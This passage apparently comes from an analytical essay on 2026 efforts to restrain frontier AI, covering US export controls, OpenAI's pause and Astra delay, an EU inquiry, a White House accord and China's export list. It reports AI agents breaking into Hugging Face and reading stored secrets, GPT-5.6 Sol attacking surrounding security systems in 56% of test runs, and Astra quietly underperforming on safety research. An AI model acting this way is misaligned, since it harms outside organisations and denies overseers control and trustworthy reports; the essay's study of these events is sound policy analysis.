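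This is what Dafoe would expect, since fear of a rival weakened a rule before it was adopted. It is harder to explain why the same administration then withdrew an American model altogether, when the Chinese model could reportedly write the same exploit. Competition with China evidently limits what American officials do, but they can still act out of alarm, and perhaps out of grudges.

After what happened to Anthropic, other developers had reason to treat the voluntary system as compulsory. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners because the government had asked it to. According to RANE (2026), a risk-analysis firm, OpenAI said it did not want such a process to become "the long-term default". The government cleared the model for a broad launch on 8 July. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues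 that the framework is voluntary in name only. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) makes a similar argument from the other side of American politics, so the criticism is harder to dismiss as partisan.

Three days after the clearance, OpenAI's agents, some of them running on GPT-5.6 Sol, began to break into Hugging Face. The government had been reviewing whether the public could safely use the model, but the break-in began during the company's own tests. A review before release cannot prevent accidents during testing unless officials also examine how developers train and test their models.

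Outsiders also cannot judge what the government is looking for. Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that, as of October, the administration had still not published the framework, so it was unclear even which models the framework covered. If control is the ability to set goals and achieve them, some officials have gained control over releases. It is hard to say the same of American society, because the public does not know the goals.

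A compulsory system would need a basis in existing law or a new law from Congress, according to Just Security. A few days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive had himself called for a legal power to block dangerous models, with protection against political favouritism. In July a Democrat and a Republican in Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. According to TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026), the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order developers to slow or shut down models after a catastrophic incident. This would give a power like the one used in June a firmer legal basis, but the department could use it only after a catastrophe had happened.

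### OpenAI's delay of Astra

After the break-in at Hugging Face that summer, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks. Its next model, Astra, which had played no part in the break-in, gave it a second reason to slow down. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical" hacking ability, meaning that it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Axios' *Exclusive: OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI's safety rules, first published in 2023, required it to slow development until it had the right safeguards.

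The delay was short. On 28 August OpenAI restarted the large training run it had paused, but kept some smaller experimental runs on hold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed that the model was Critical and judged the safeguards good enough for release. Two days later the first organisations had access to the model, and OpenAI promised it to all paying ChatGPT users within days, with tighter limits on advanced hacking work. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) only that the release had slipped by "a certain number of weeks".

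OpenAI found that the model was as dangerous as it had feared, but its rules allowed release at that level with safeguards, and it released the model. OpenAI had written those rules itself, and it also measured the danger and decided when the safeguards were sufficient. It was also rewriting the rules during the delay. Such a promise can bind a company for a few weeks, when breaking it would be embarrassing. It would be much harder to keep if a rival had just taken half of OpenAI's customers.

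The changes to how OpenAI builds models have outlasted the delay. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes stronger isolation for programs that agents write and more barriers between the company's research computers and the internet. With the wider monitoring that OpenAI introduced after the break-in, the monitored work needs roughly 20% more computing power. That is expensive, but the computing power of the chips sold each quarter grows by 20% in about ten weeks. A rich developer can afford the monitoring, but a rival that skips it gets more work from the same chips, just as the claims firms that stopped checking could charge less.

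The changes may also have improved the model. OpenAI built a test from the hardest ExploitGym tasks, in which an agent could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the problem. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. These are OpenAI's own results, and Astra later turned out to do worse work on safety research without disclosing it. Still, the difference suggests that developers can train models to respect boundaries if they make it a priority.

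A developer near the front can pause alone for some weeks without falling too far behind, but probably not for half a year. This is a rough estimate based on the longest tasks that the best agents can finish, which have been doubling in length about every 3.6 months. If OpenAI had stopped everything from 21 July, when it announced the break-in, until 28 August, a rival that carried on at this pace would have lengthened the tasks its agents could finish by only 27%. After six months, those tasks would be more than three times as long.

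Anthropic did not stop. Four days before OpenAI described its pause, Anthropic had said its safeguards made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, and that "neither is stopping". OpenAI also had selfish reasons to pause. Its agents had read the company's stored secrets, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, thought more OpenAI researchers would have left without a pause. That fits Dafoe's view that firms fix what costs them money. But OpenAI accepted a delay while its main rival carried on, which the simplest version of his theory would not predict.

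### Europe's inquiry

The European Union has clearer legal powers than those the US government has used, but it has moved much more slowly. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce the risks those models pose. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026.

Constantin (2026) writes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, citing a Euronews report, that the inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic began with documents both companies had voluntarily handed over about their agents' attacks on other organisations. The AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Such requests to developers cover outside evaluation, how companies monitor the use of their models, and security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

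*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could start in December or January. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission had so far "only sent requests for information". By then, five months had passed since the break-in at Hugging Face, and OpenAI had paused, changed its methods and released another generation of models.

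The European Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. For a developer with sales of $50 billion, the maximum would be $1.5 billion, less than the big cloud companies now spend on buildings and equipment in a day. The Commission's power to restrict a model's access to the European market, which The Next Web described in August, is a stronger threat because no American developer would lightly give up that many customers.

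It is uncertain whether either power covers what happened. The AI Act exempts research, and lawyers have questioned whether it can reach incidents during testing. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the attacks could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The companies have a reasonable case, since lawmakers did not want to regulate every experiment. But the models involved included GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.7, which the companies sell. It would also be strange to call an experiment internal when it ran on another company's servers.

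If the lawyers are right, Europe has the same gap as the United States. Its powers would begin when a company puts a model on the market, but several of the year's worst incidents happened before then or in tests outside ordinary use. If the Commission wins, developers everywhere may have to change how they test, because hardly any would keep a separate, less careful laboratory for models they did not intend to sell in Europe.

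### The White House accord and China's export list

On 29 September AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments by the companies. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI. Reuters reported in December that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

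The auditors are therefore supposed to arrive a month before the standards. This is understandable because hiring takes time, but nobody can yet say what would make a company fail an audit. The accord could still change how developers work. A good auditor, for example, might have asked OpenAI why it was running hacking tests without its usual monitoring. But none of the dates Reuters reported requires a company to delay or withdraw a model, and a company that signs voluntarily can presumably also leave.

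On 16 October, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft would cover companies that deploy restricted models abroad, but not foreigners who use a Chinese model through a website or an app. It would exempt technology that is already public and offer simpler licensing for open-source exports. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

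The draft closely mirrors the American order of June, which cut off foreigners who used a model over the internet. Both measures restrict foreign access to a country's AI, but neither limits what its own companies may build. China's commerce ministry says one of its aims is to prevent misuse. That may be sincere, since a government has good reason not to want its own hacking tools turned against it, but a country that wanted only to stay ahead could have written much the same list.

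### Data centres and abandoned uses

Large AI models are trained in data centres, so a town that refuses to host one has some say over AI. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against bringing a huge proposed data centre called Project Blue into the city, after residents objected to the water and electricity it would use. The developer redesigned it with air cooling instead of water cooling and pursued it outside the city limits. The residents' objections changed the design, which matters in a desert, but did not settle whether the data centre would be built.

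Higher levels of government can also overrule local opposition. The NAACP, a civil-rights organisation, sued Elon Musk's company xAI, alleging that it had built dozens of gas turbines for a data centre in Mississippi without the necessary permits and was polluting nearby, mostly Black neighbourhoods. Anderson, Frazier and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Security*, report that the Justice Department then intervened to end the lawsuit, which it had never done before in a citizens' suit against a private company. In the same month, the government was holding back another company's models while helping xAI keep its turbines running, so the state can support AI development as well as restrain it.

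People have also given up a few uses of AI. In 2021 Facebook stopped recognising faces in users' photographs and said it would delete the face data of more than a billion people. The feature worked and many people liked it, but regulators and privacy campaigners objected to it. Three years later, its parent company Meta began testing facial recognition again, to catch advertisements that misuse celebrities' faces and to help people recover their accounts. These uses were easier to defend than the original one, which Meta did not bring back.

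Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has forbidden employers and schools to use AI to infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. It also bans some forms of social scoring. These bans are lasting refusals of a technology on largely moral grounds, which Ellul thought almost impossible. However, software that reads emotions from faces is not very reliable, so European employers may not have given up much. A ban on agents that process insurance claims more cheaply than clerks would be a far better test of Ellul's view, but no government seems to have tried one.

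### What stopped, what changed and what carried on

The table compares the main interventions of 2026. For China's controls and the accord, the last column lists what the companies must do next.

| Intervention | Compulsory? | What it held up | What remained in early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Yes | Public access to Fable for 19 days | A stricter filter and earlier government access |
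| Limited release of GPT-5.6 | Not formally | The broad launch for 12 days | Government reviews under unpublished rules |
| OpenAI's training pause | No | Some training for two weeks, the largest run for longer | Stronger isolation and monitoring |
| Delay of Astra | Only under OpenAI's own rules | The release for some weeks | Limits on advanced hacking work |
| EU inquiry | Yes | Nothing so far | Possible formal proceedings |
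| White House accord | No | Nothing so far | Auditors by 31 December |
| China's proposed export controls | Yes | Nothing known so far | Advance registration of exports |

People have stopped individual models, but only for a few weeks at a time. OpenAI also gave up the internal research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face, though it had never planned to sell that model. Even a permanent ban on one product would not have achieved much. If the government had kept Fable 5 off the market for good, people could probably still have downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model of similar general ability, within five months.

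The Commerce Department could stop Fable because it ran on computers that Anthropic controlled. Developers lose that control once they publish a model's weights, as *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) points out. American companies want to keep publishing weights. In July, 235 companies signed a letter organised by Microsoft, and OpenAI signed it later. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) reads the letter as an argument against any government limits on open models.

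Developers have also changed how they build models, and these changes are more durable. The best examples are OpenAI's isolation and monitoring, and Moonshot's removal of hacking material. The companies made these changes themselves, in OpenAI's case after an accident. Governments may take over some of this work through the accord and the AI Act, but so far they have mostly influenced the filters and release dates of finished models.

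Nobody has slowed AI development as a whole. Chip sales kept growing, and by December both OpenAI and Anthropic were selling newer models than those delayed in the summer. But many people in the industry now say openly that they may need to slow down. On 28 July, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, including some chief executives and chief scientists, asked the US government for help doing so. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* quotes their request for an international effort to develop tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

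They asked for tools, not a slowdown, so signing committed them to very little. Anthropic had gone further in June by proposing a worldwide system to suspend the development of the most advanced AI, but only if no competitor used the pause to get ahead. The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers* (2026) says this condition is widely seen as nearly impossible to meet soon. The condition is a sensible answer to the problem of the ten developers, each of whom would rather wait if the others did, though a cynic would say Anthropic knew that nobody could satisfy it.

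### Two readings of the year

An optimist can point out that controlling AI has proved easier than people thought. One letter was enough to remove a product that Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and the economy did not collapse. OpenAI postponed its most important release and remained among the leaders. If officials and executives can remove or delay models when they choose, then the claim that nobody can stop AI is false, at least for single models controlled by large companies.

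A pessimist could fairly answer that most of these actions were brief, voluntary or meant to give someone a competitive advantage. The compulsory withdrawal lasted under three weeks, the accord is voluntary, and Lutnick presented even Fable's return as good for America's lead. The European inquiry is an exception because it is neither brief nor voluntary, but it has not yet stopped anything.

The weakest of these complaints is that the restraints were brief. A car recall ends when the manufacturer has repaired the brakes, and it has still worked. Voluntary action also has some value, as OpenAI's monitoring shows. The complaint about winning is more serious, because a government that restrains AI to stay ahead will lift the restraints when they put it behind.

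The most useful evidence is therefore what developers gave up when a rival did not. OpenAI gave up some weeks and used a fifth more computing power for the work it monitors, and Moonshot gave up some of its model's hacking ability. These sacrifices count against the idea that competition leaves no choice, but they were small enough for a leading developer to bear. No government or company has yet held back a leading model for long enough to let a rival overtake it. Any that tried would want to know whether its rivals had stopped too. The 1,134 employees asked Washington to help develop tools for checking this, among other things.
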